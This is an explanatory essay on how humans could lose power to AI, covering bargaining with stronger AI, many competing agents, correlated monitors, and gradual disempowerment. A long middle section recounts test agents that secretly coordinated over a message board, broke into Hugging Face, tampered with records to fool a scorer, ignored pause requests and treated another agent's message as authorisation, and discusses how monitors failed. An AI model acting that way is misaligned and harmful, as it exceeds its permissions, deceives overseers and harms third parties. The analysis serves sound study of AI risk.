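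Goldstein describes a similar coordination problem that arises once a war has begun. Both sides may prefer a limited war to total war, but each must believe that the other will observe the same limits. Human armies can base these limits on shared landmarks and customs, such as a shoreline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the taboo on nuclear weapons. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating symmetries deliberately, perhaps by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by announcing which computing cluster humans would destroy for each city an AI destroyed.

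As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade promotes peace among people. They are weaker evidence about AI agents, which, unlike people, might suddenly become many times more capable and stop finding humans useful.

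### What humans could sell

An AI that is better than humans at everything might still buy their work. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in legal fees. Betty is slower but charges $300, so Alice hires her. Economists call this comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI that wants to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so it can use all its computing time for mathematics.

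A bargain in which the AI employs people works only if employing them doesn't use up whatever the AI is shortest of. An AI that is short of computer chips can pay people in food, energy or medical discoveries, since people don't need AI chips to live. But if it is short of energy, and can maintain its servers with less energy than people need, it has no reason to employ people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

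Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than conquest. Alice gains $200 by hiring Betty, but if she could take Betty's savings without being caught or force her to work for nothing, the $200 alone wouldn't be a reason to refrain. Trade protects people if the AI would lose enough by attacking, perhaps because war would destroy equipment or because people work better when they are free.

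Trade can change the balance of power, because one of the main things an AI would want to buy is computing time, which could make it stronger. Many profitable sales could add up to the kind of shift in power that led humans to fight first in the two-period example. Salib and Goldstein's proposal addresses part of this danger by not giving AI agents a right to improve or copy themselves, or a general right to privacy that could hide new capabilities. They also argue that an AI with property would have something to lose, so the law could deter it with fines and other penalties. These penalties would work only while humans are strong enough to enforce them.

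### Bargaining with a much stronger AI

Both papers are about AI agents roughly as powerful as humans. Salib and Goldstein say that AI systems that could reliably overpower humanity may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Goldstein compares this case, to which models of strategic conflict no longer apply, to people stepping on anthills.

A deal may still be possible, but it would leave humans with very little. If the AI would win with probability 0.99 and suffer losses worth 0.01 of the prize, it won't accept less than 0.98 of the prize. Humans could improve their position by increasing the AI's losses from an attack. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible system that would automatically destroy resources the AI wants if it took over. If this raised the AI's losses to 0.3, humans could keep up to 0.31. But the AI would have to believe that the system worked and be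 unable to disable it, and an accident could destroy things that people need too.

Humans can lose power even if they and the AI never fight. In the version of the two-period example where the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.75, humans can reasonably choose not to fight, because each settlement is better for them than war. But they will have at most 0.35 of the prize in the second period, whereas at the AI's original strength they could have kept between 0.6 and 0.8 of a single prize.

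How bad a bargain would be for humans depends on what is being divided. If it is the resources of distant galaxies, people might live very well on a small share. Bales would call this disenfranchisement without incapacitation. If it is the energy and land people depend on, a settlement that both sides prefer to war could still leave many people unable to support themselves.

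## Do many competing AI agents make human disempowerment more or less likely?

In the bargaining models, AI is a single party facing humanity. In practice, many companies and governments would run many AI agents, so whether humans lose power depends partly on facts about deployment that the theorems don't settle, such as how many agents run, what they can access, who can stop them, and how careful their owners are. The robot arm could have the same reward function whether it is the only arm or one of a thousand, and whether it controls the timber store or can only lift what the carpenter hands it.

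Carlsmith uses "deployment" for the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and starts to influence the world, even if only through people who follow its advice. He calls deployment unintentional if nobody decided to release the system, which could happen if it broke out of its testing environment and gained real influence.

### Why companies might release unsafe systems

If a technology is hard to make safe, people may not use it. Carlsmith points out that if nobody could build reliable planes, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Failures are also expensive for the company responsible. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith is therefore less worried about AI systems that misbehave openly than about systems that pass their tests and are extremely useful.

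He illustrates how hard it could be to leave such a system unused by imagining that scientists create chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines or military strategies. The chimpanzees have no wish to help anyone and would take power if that got them more food. A pandemic would still create strong pressure to use them, and politicians and companies that refused would lose to rivals that didn't. The more people relied on the chimpanzees, the more opportunities the chimpanzees would have to take power.

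An unsafe system is also more likely to be released when more companies can decide to release it. Suppose ten companies have each built the same unsafe system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win the auction.

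Competition can also make companies less careful than they would like to be. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If both test thoroughly or both hurry, each gets 50. If only one hurries, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A system released in a hurry has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that costs each company 500 and the rest of the world 50,000.

A company that hurries gains 30 in sales and adds only 0.02 × 500 = 10 to its expected losses, whatever the other company does. So both hurry, and each expects 50 − 10 − 10 = 30 instead of the 50 it could have had if neither had hurried. The rest of the world can expect to lose about 2,000.

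Carlsmith doesn't think such a race is inevitable. Pharmaceutical companies also gain by being first, but market forces, regulation and legal liability may be enough to stop them from racing to the bottom on safety. Suppose the law made a company in the example pay a further 2,000 for any disaster it caused. Hurrying would then add 50 to its expected losses but still bring in only 30, so both companies would test thoroughly. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and it would be much harder to impose such a penalty on a government racing a rival state.

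### Power shared among many AI systems

Carlsmith argues that humans could lose just as much to many competing AI systems of similar strength as to a single system that comes to rule the world, as happens in some accounts of AI takeover. Chimpanzees have almost no power compared with humans, even though no single person or institution rules the world today. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable AI systems were seeking power in ways nobody intended and were also driving most scientific, technological and economic growth.

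Comparisons with chimpanzees have limits, some of which Carlsmith acknowledges. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. They also did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI systems. When two groups of humans fight, chimpanzees have little to offer either side. But people own the computers, power stations and land that AI systems would need, at least at first, so they might be useful allies to one AI system against another.

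### Allies and rivals

One argument that having many AI agents protects humans is that any attempt to take power has to overcome opposition. Writing in 2021, Carlsmith expected a world with advanced AI agents to have much better defences against them than the world had then. People would have specialised AI tools and some AI systems that behaved as intended. A system seeking power might also have to compete with others seeking it. Such opposition would affect whether a system tried to take power at all, since Tarsney found that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

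Suppose AI system A has a strength of 45, AI system B has 35, and humans have 20. Also suppose each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total strength involved. If A attacks humans and B stands aside, A's chance of winning is 45/65, or about 69%. If B joins the humans, A's chance falls to 45%.

B has a selfish reason to join the humans against A. Together they would have a 55% chance of winning, but if A defeated the humans, B would face A alone with at most a 44% chance. B therefore benefits from keeping humans strong enough to be useful allies.

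But A could offer B part of whatever they took from the humans, and together they would win with probability 80%. B might refuse because it expected A to turn on it next. If the two could make an agreement that both trusted, though, the humans would be worse off than if they faced A alone. The humans would not be safe even if they allied with B and won, because B would then be nearly twice as strong as they are and would no longer need them against A.

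Carlsmith mentions that copies of one AI system might coordinate and share information much better than groups of people. He also thinks systems with fairly different objectives might coordinate against humans. If so, the balance of power depends more on which AI systems can trust one another than on how many there are.

People can also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If each of three monitors catches 80% of attempts to break the rules, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss an attempt with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they are copies of one model and miss the same attempts, that probability is 20%, the same as with one monitor.

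### One hundred agents

Running more agents also gives more of them a chance to try. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of attempting to take power, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose all 100 agents are copies of one model, with a 1% chance that their shared disposition leads them to try. The chance of any attempt is then only 1%, but if one agent tries, they all do. With independent agents, the chance that at least five try is about 0.3%.

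The average number of attempts is one in both cases. Which case is more dangerous depends on how much the agents gain by acting together:

| Chance that a lone attempt succeeds | Chance that 100 together succeed | Overall risk, independent agents | Overall risk, shared disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | About 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50% | About 4.9% | 0.5% |

As a rough rule, the shared disposition is more dangerous if a lone agent's chance of success is less than a hundredth of the chance that all 100 would succeed together. This condition seems more likely to hold for disempowering humanity than for stealing money from one bank, because a single agent could rob a bank but would find it much harder to overcome every government.

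Independent agents also give more warning. If one agent tries to seize power and fails, people can investigate it and change how they train or supervise the rest. If the agents share a disposition to seize power, there may be no sign of trouble until they all act.

Real deployments would probably fall between these cases, because many agents would run on a smaller number of models. With ten models and ten copies of each, the chance that at least one group tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. Different models can also share weaknesses, for instance if their makers use similar training methods. Carlsmith notes that correlation can help, since an easy way of making AI systems safe would tend to make all of them safe.

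These calculations assume that each agent's disposition is fixed before any of them acts. They leave out cases where an agent would have behaved well alone but misbehaves because others have already started.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, this happened on a large scale during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. Agents that should have been working separately found ways to communicate, and hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own inquiry.

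The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of data, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks without the safeguards it uses for its public products. Some of the tasks were impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

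Agents that were stuck looked for ways around the test. On July 8, one of them left a request for help in a shared service that the agents used to install software, and others found it and replied. About 1,200 agents came to use the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. According to METR, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

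The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. Agents also developed rules for asking others to wait or vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

The agents didn't always coordinate well. Some overwrote each other's files or ignored requests to pause, and one group complained that another agent's traffic was blocking its work. But they weren't rivals of the kind a balance of power requires, because one agent could pass its test without making another fail. To test whether rivals would check one another, an experimenter would need to give agents conflicting goals, for instance by letting only one in ten pass, and then see whether they reported each other's cheating or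 still helped each other cheat.

### What the agents wanted

The main purpose of the attack was to find information that would help the agents fool an automated scorer, not to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

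METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
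| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

METR's investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, so the exact figures may be wrong, though they fit the messages and reasoning that METR quotes.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might teach the others something about the scorer. METR also saw little sign of agents leaving the shared work to others while they concentrated on their own tasks. The agents cooperated to a striking degree, but their sacrifices may have been smaller than they look. Many volunteers had little of their computing budget left, or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent with a large budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero.

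### Why so many agents joined

The agents did not behave independently. OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication began when agents applied a habit from training in which they were supposed to work together. It also found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. Hundreds of copies of the model would have had the same tendencies during the test. Other companies may have the same problem, since METR refers to reports of similar message boards in incidents involving their agents.

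The agents also influenced one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't allow this. Another agent then posted a message that told it to go ahead and gave a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

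A few agents did decide that the attack was unethical and left the group. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulative. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. So AI agents can act as a check on one another, even when they run on nearly identical models. But METR found that ethical doubts very rarely limited what the agents did. An agent that only leaves the group also doesn't stop the others from continuing.

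The investigation shows how checks can fail together. Three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as an innocent one. The investigators never caught it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

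### Who could have stopped them

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using a board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board. The leaders handling the outage didn't know the board's significance. Within about a day of the tests resuming, the agents had new ways to communicate.

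The attack slowed early on July 12, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped simultaneously. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until July 19, when another alarm led staff to start shutting down the tests. By METR's and OpenAI's accounts, people and outside processes ended the activity, rather than opposition from other agents.

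Better safeguards would probably have made a large difference. When OpenAI later measured how readily a model would break into infrastructure during the same test, it found that adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own figures, and its researchers improved some of their monitors with hindsight. Still, a difference this large shows that we can learn little from a theorem about goals without knowing how the agents are deployed.

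OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alarms, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This could help while an agent depends on computers that its developer controls. Carlsmith describes a much harder case, in which an AI system has made so many backup copies that destroying them all would require something as drastic as shutting down the internet.

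### Access for a task and power over people

The incident offers some support for instrumental convergence. OpenAI says some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to gather access, information and login details that might be useful to the group. The agents had different tasks and nobody had told them to seek these resources, yet many found the same ones useful.

But nearly all the agents were trying to pass the same kind of test, and most ran on the same model, so the incident doesn't show that agents with widely different final goals would behave this way. The test also rewarded breaking into software, which took the same skills the agents then used elsewhere.

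This behaviour is even further from seeking lasting power over people. An agent that wants access to finish a task may have no use for it afterwards. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems would give the agents a way to alter their tests, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no such connection. Its record ends soon afterwards, though, so its run may have been over. Agents also tampered with records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, they meant to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. Some accepted the end of their own runs to help the group, which we would not expect if each agent wanted above all to keep itself going. As Bostrom noted, however, a software agent with many copies may care little about the survival of any one of them.

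Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more alarmed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity. To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group might recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its AI development. If governments and armies came to depend on the resulting systems, the group could then seize power by force.

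A commenter on Cotra's post replied that the agents may only have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and found that communicating and hiding information helped, without being rogue in any deep sense. This explanation fits the incident well, but it is only partly reassuring. Hugging Face suffered the same breach either way, and an agent with a longer or more ambitious task might have reason to keep its access longer.

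It would be more informative to see what agents do with their access once it no longer helps with any task. If they gave it up or ignored it, that would support the commenter's explanation. If they hid it, passed it on to later agents, and resisted attempts to remove it, Cotra's prediction would look much stronger. Some agents did share their notes and discoveries as their runs ended, but the agents that received them were still trying to pass the test. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

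### What people do after a warning

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", a term that Carlsmith used in 2021 for attempts to gain power by systems still weak enough for people to correct. He expects such warnings to help. A frightening AI failure might lead to new laws, international agreements or bans, just as countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents, perhaps more than they should have.

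He gives several reasons not to rely on this. People can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at judging which attempts would fail, so warnings may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. Some companies or governments may carry on despite the warnings because they think the risk is small or the rewards are worth it.

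After the incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, which it says significantly hurt its research. It also expects many other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to become comparably capable soon. In the two-company example, a company that tests thoroughly while its rival hurries gets 20 in sales instead of 50 and still bears the risk of a disaster caused by its rival. A single company would therefore find it hard to pause for long unless its competitors also slowed down or governments required them to.

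## Can humans lose power to AI that does not seek it?

People could also lose power to AI systems that aren't trying to gain any. Suppose the carpenter shares her workshop with an apprentice, and the robot arm helps only him. It stacks his timber wherever suits him, even if this blocks her way to the saw. The arm gains nothing for itself and has no goal that concerns her, but she can do less than before.

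Researchers have studied assistants like this with a theorem and simulations. Researchers have also long studied how people come to rely on automated systems, but the argument that an AI adviser could gradually take control from people rests on theorems about a simplified model. The claim that whole societies could lose control in a similar way rests on arguments and hypothetical scenarios.

### Empowerment

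Empowerment is the information that an agent's actions carry about its later situation. Suppose the carpenter picks at random among four actions, each taking her to a different part of the workshop. Anyone who sees where she ends up can tell which action she took, so her actions carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the result. If timber blocks two routes, and she stays where she is when she tries either, the figure falls to 1.5 bits. If timber blocks all four, her empowerment is 0.

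The general formula is the mutual information between an action A and a later state S:

I(A; S) = the average of log₂ [P(S given A) / P(S)]

The original measure is the largest value this can take, while a variant called effective empowerment uses the probabilities with which the agent actually takes each action.

Unlike POWER, empowerment isn't defined in terms of goals, so a person can have high POWER and no empowerment. Suppose the AI finds out whether the carpenter wants a chair or a shelf and makes it for her, whatever she does. She gets a reward of 1 with either goal, so her POWER is 1 by Stavrianos and Turner's definition. But her actions don't affect the outcome, so her empowerment is 0. People who care mainly about getting what they want may not mind this, but the carpenter depends on the AI continuing to make what she wants.

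### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an AI assistant that serves one person, the user, in a space shared with a bystander. The assistant's objective doesn't mention the bystander. They add up the bystander's discounted effective empowerment over time and compare the total under the trained assistant with the total under a reference assistant that acts at random. They count the bystander as disempowered if the total is lower under the trained assistant. Harris and Suo's published results did not include such a comparison.

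The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment, compared with the reference, but cost the bystander at least some amount d. Let N be the discounted number of extra times that the trained assistant chooses such actions. Let G be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. Then the bystander loses empowerment overall if

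N × d > G

For example, if N is 6, d is 0.5 and G is 2, the bystander loses at least 3 from the trade-offs and regains at most 2 from the other changes. One special case is closing a bottleneck, such as a doorway, when this helps the user and limits where the bystander can go.

The theorem is mostly bookkeeping. It doesn't predict when an assistant will choose trade-off actions, and its proof doesn't use the size of the user's gain. The loss assigned to each action also includes the action's later effects, so the sum can count the same loss more than once. If ten successive actions all lead to one locked door, and the door causes the bystander a loss of 1, each action counts as a loss of 1 and the total is 10. G therefore has to be large enough to correct for the repeated counting, and requiring this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

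The simulations provide more information. In a grid of five by five cells with walls and movable boxes, the user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, collect a reward of 1, and get a new goal somewhere else. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained assistants with two objectives, one to maximise the user's empowerment and the other to work out the user's goal and help the user reach it. The bystander lost empowerment in the following shares of layouts:

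| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small. If an assistant had no systematic effect on bystanders and the measurements varied at random, about half the layouts would show a loss. Rates near 50% are therefore weak evidence of harm, and Yang and colleagues don't report how much bystanders lose on average. The 96% is much harder to attribute to chance. An assistant with that objective repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment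 had less reason to do this, because its calculations already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

The random reference may also explain part of the drop to 27%. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so by accident, so a trained assistant that rarely does will look good by comparison. The reference also matters in another layout, where a box trapped the bystander in a corner. The trained assistant left the box there because the user never had a goal in that corner. The bystander counted as losing empowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box.

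The experiments measure something narrower than the definition. Under the literal definition, effective empowerment would be zero for someone who always takes the one action that seems best, because an action that is certain carries no information. The experiments avoid this by estimating empowerment over three steps in which everyone, including the assistant, moves at random. The estimates therefore reflect the positions the trained assistant has created, but not how it would respond to the bystander's next move.

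Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Someone would have to decide how much weight to give each person, and with many bystanders, the assistant would need information about what each of them could do.

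In these experiments, power moves from other humans to the users. That could be serious if only a few people had capable assistants, but it isn't a loss for humanity as a whole.

### Advice that people stop checking

An old proposal for making a powerful AI safe is to let it only answer questions, since people can always ignore what it tells them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that this freedom may hold for a single answer but erode over a long relationship. In his model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. In each round, the person does what the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes:

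next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. If reliance does not fade and η is 0.01 for every message, reliance rises from 0 to 1% after one message and to about 63% after a hundred.

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee for themselves even if the adviser chooses the worst possible messages. He proves that this guarantee never rises as ε rises, whatever the person's goal. The result holds for each goal separately, so it needs no probability distribution over goals. He avoids one because critics of the POWER theorems have focused on that assumption.

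The proof requires the adviser to be able to recommend anything the person could have done alone. A more influential adviser can then imitate a less influential one by telling the person to do what they would have done anyway. Without this condition, more influence can leave the adviser worse off. For example, an adviser that wants the carpenter to build a chair but can only tell her to build a shelf does better if she ignores the advice.

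If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, a reliance of 5% could lower it by up to 5 out of a possible total of 10, because one bad step can spoil many later ones. The actual loss may be much smaller.

Oberman then asks when an adviser would deliberately build reliance. Suppose its training rewards it for users' approval. A message that builds reliance, perhaps through flattery, is slightly less useful and costs the adviser c in approval now. But a user who relies on the adviser questions it less, so each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round. If reliance never fades, the first such message pays for itself when

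α × η × γ / (1 − γ) > c

With α = 1, η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, this requires γ to be above about 0.909. At γ = 0.95, the adviser's best policy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until ε reaches about 47%, and then give helpful answers forever. At γ = 0.99, it keeps building reliance until ε reaches about 90%. Whether humans lose control therefore depends on how patient the adviser is and how long the relationship lasts.

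This adviser seeks influence, but only as a means to approval. Reliance can grow without any such incentive. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an AI for driving directions, finds them usually right, stops checking them, and a year later couldn't find the way alone. Here reliance grows because the advice is good. In the model, helpful answers build no reliance, but if they did, then by the same equation the person could guarantee less, even with an adviser that didn't care about influence.

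#### Which safeguards help

A safety check on individual messages doesn't help in this model. No message can change the person's behaviour by more than the current ε, so if the check uses ε as its limit, every message passes even as ε rises. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose in future, but it doesn't undo past harm, such as the loss of a saw that the carpenter sold on the adviser's recommendation.

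Resetting reliance after each session can remove the incentive to build it. In the example with γ = 0.95, building reliance in the first round of a 15-round session gains the adviser about 0.097 in later approval, less than the 0.1 it gives up. In a 16-round session the gain is about 0.102, so the adviser builds reliance, but only once. This raises reliance to 1%, and the person's loss remains tiny.

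Wiping the software's memory also may not change the user's habits. Oberman allows for this by letting reliance restart above zero after a reset, in which case the adviser can still have a lot of influence within a session. Caps and resets both limit useful advice and continuity along with the harmful kind.

The model leaves out people learning from advice and then making their own plan, which is one of the main ways people use advice. For example, a driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a different detour. The model also omits changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practise. Because the guarantee assumes a hostile adviser, it can fall even while excellent advice makes the person better off. Oberman's overall measure of loss accounts for this benefit. The values of α, η and c are illustrative, so the theorems show how an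 incentive to build reliance could arise, but not how strong it is for any real product.

### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a similar concern to the economy, culture and states. They call the process gradual disempowerment, in contrast to a sudden takeover. People influence institutions partly through deliberate means such as votes and purchases, and partly because institutions can't run without them. A company has to offer its workers something, and a government can't entirely ignore the people who pay its taxes and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can weaken both forms of influence as it replaces human labour and thinking, even if it improves only in small steps.

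Suppose taxes on people's work provide 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike then costs the government that 80% for as long as the strike lasts. If AI systems take over most work and the share falls to 8%, the same strike costs it only 8%. People can still vote, but they have lost a way to put pressure on a government that ignores their votes or abolishes elections.

Competition could push companies and states in this direction against their wishes. Suppose companies where people approve the major decisions grow by 5% a year, and companies that leave those decisions to AI grow by 10%. If the automated companies start with a tenth of the economy, they will have more than half of it after 50 years and over 90% after 100. This happens even if no company changes its policy and no AI system tries to gain power. States might face similar pressure if armies or ministries that waited for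 human approval reacted more slowly than their rivals.

### The same outcome from different agents

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry them out. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others continue and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, commented (as tkgilbert) that such outcomes are easier to explain by roles and market structure than by what particular firms do.

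Critch illustrates the idea with several versions of a story about a "production web". In one version, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. Automated companies trade more and more with one another and eventually need nothing from human workers or suppliers. They sell people cheap goods, so hardly anyone can show a court that the companies have done harm. People come to agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, but by then they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies finally use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

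In another version, the software automates engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster. Each story ends the same way. Critch also imagines two countries that have promised to retaliate massively against any attack. A faulty detection system starts a war whether it launches the weapons itself or misinforms officials who have orders to launch them.

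He concludes that making each AI system safe may not be enough. People may also need to reduce the competitive pressure or create better ways for competitors to cooperate. He adds that some processes of this kind could be useful, such as a market in which organisations compete to provide good regulation.

The stories show that the outcome is conceivable, but each story's author chose both its beginning and its end. They can't show whether the process would still occur with different companies, laws or prices, because nobody has tested that. A simulation in which companies could choose how much to automate and governments could respond would be a better test, although its results would still depend on the assumed cost of keeping people in charge.

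### Would aligned AI prevent it?

One objection is that AI systems that really served their owners would warn them and help them avoid such an outcome. The systems in Critch's stories look more like ordinary misaligned AI than AI that does what people want. He describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce successful business practices. In his fastest version, automated organisations send armed drones to pressure political leaders.

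The process doesn't require disobedient AI. A company's board might tell its AI chief executive to stop asking for approval because the delays were losing business. The AI could warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less well, and the board could accept this to keep up with competitors. Every board might prefer that all companies kept their checks, but not want to be the only one that did. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi expects people to hand over power voluntarily in this way even if developers align AI with its users, and regards this as the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

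The strength of this pressure depends on how much human control slows a company's growth. Having people approve every decision might slow it a great deal, but having them set the company's aims, review its results and decide who gets the profits might barely slow it at all. An aligned company could invest as efficiently as its rivals and still use the proceeds for people. In the growth example, if human control reduced annual growth only from 10% to 9.9%, the automated companies' share would rise from 10% to 10.4% in 50 years. But this lighter form of control works only if the AI remains faithful when nobody is checking most of its decisions.

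Aligned AI might also help competitors agree to keep people in charge and verify that everyone complies. That would address the problem more directly than warning one owner. But an AI that serves a single company will also help that company negotiate for its own advantage, and competition law may prevent companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down. So governments would probably have to take part.

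### Could institutions adapt?

Governments could tax automated companies, give people shares in them, or require human approval for some decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could leave people without jobs and unable to afford basic necessities. Whether people without jobs could afford necessities depends on public policy, because those with enough income from shares or public payments wouldn't need wages. They could still have little influence over institutions that no longer needed their work, which would leave them comfortable but disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

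Critch answers this kind of optimism with his story about countries that relax their rules to attract business. But he also cites research on races to the top and to the middle, in which competition leads to higher or moderate standards. A country with reliable courts and safe products might attract companies too. The outcome may therefore differ between industries, which makes it hard to defend a general prediction that competition will take control away from people.

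*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also tend to assume that AI keeps improving while human influence declines. Mass unemployment might reduce demand for what automated companies sell, or lead voters to restrict those companies, and a war could interrupt the supply of computer chips. Any of these could slow AI development before people had lost most of their power. A slowdown would help people most if it came early, because a government that still depends on its citizens' taxes has more reason to give them a lasting share of control.
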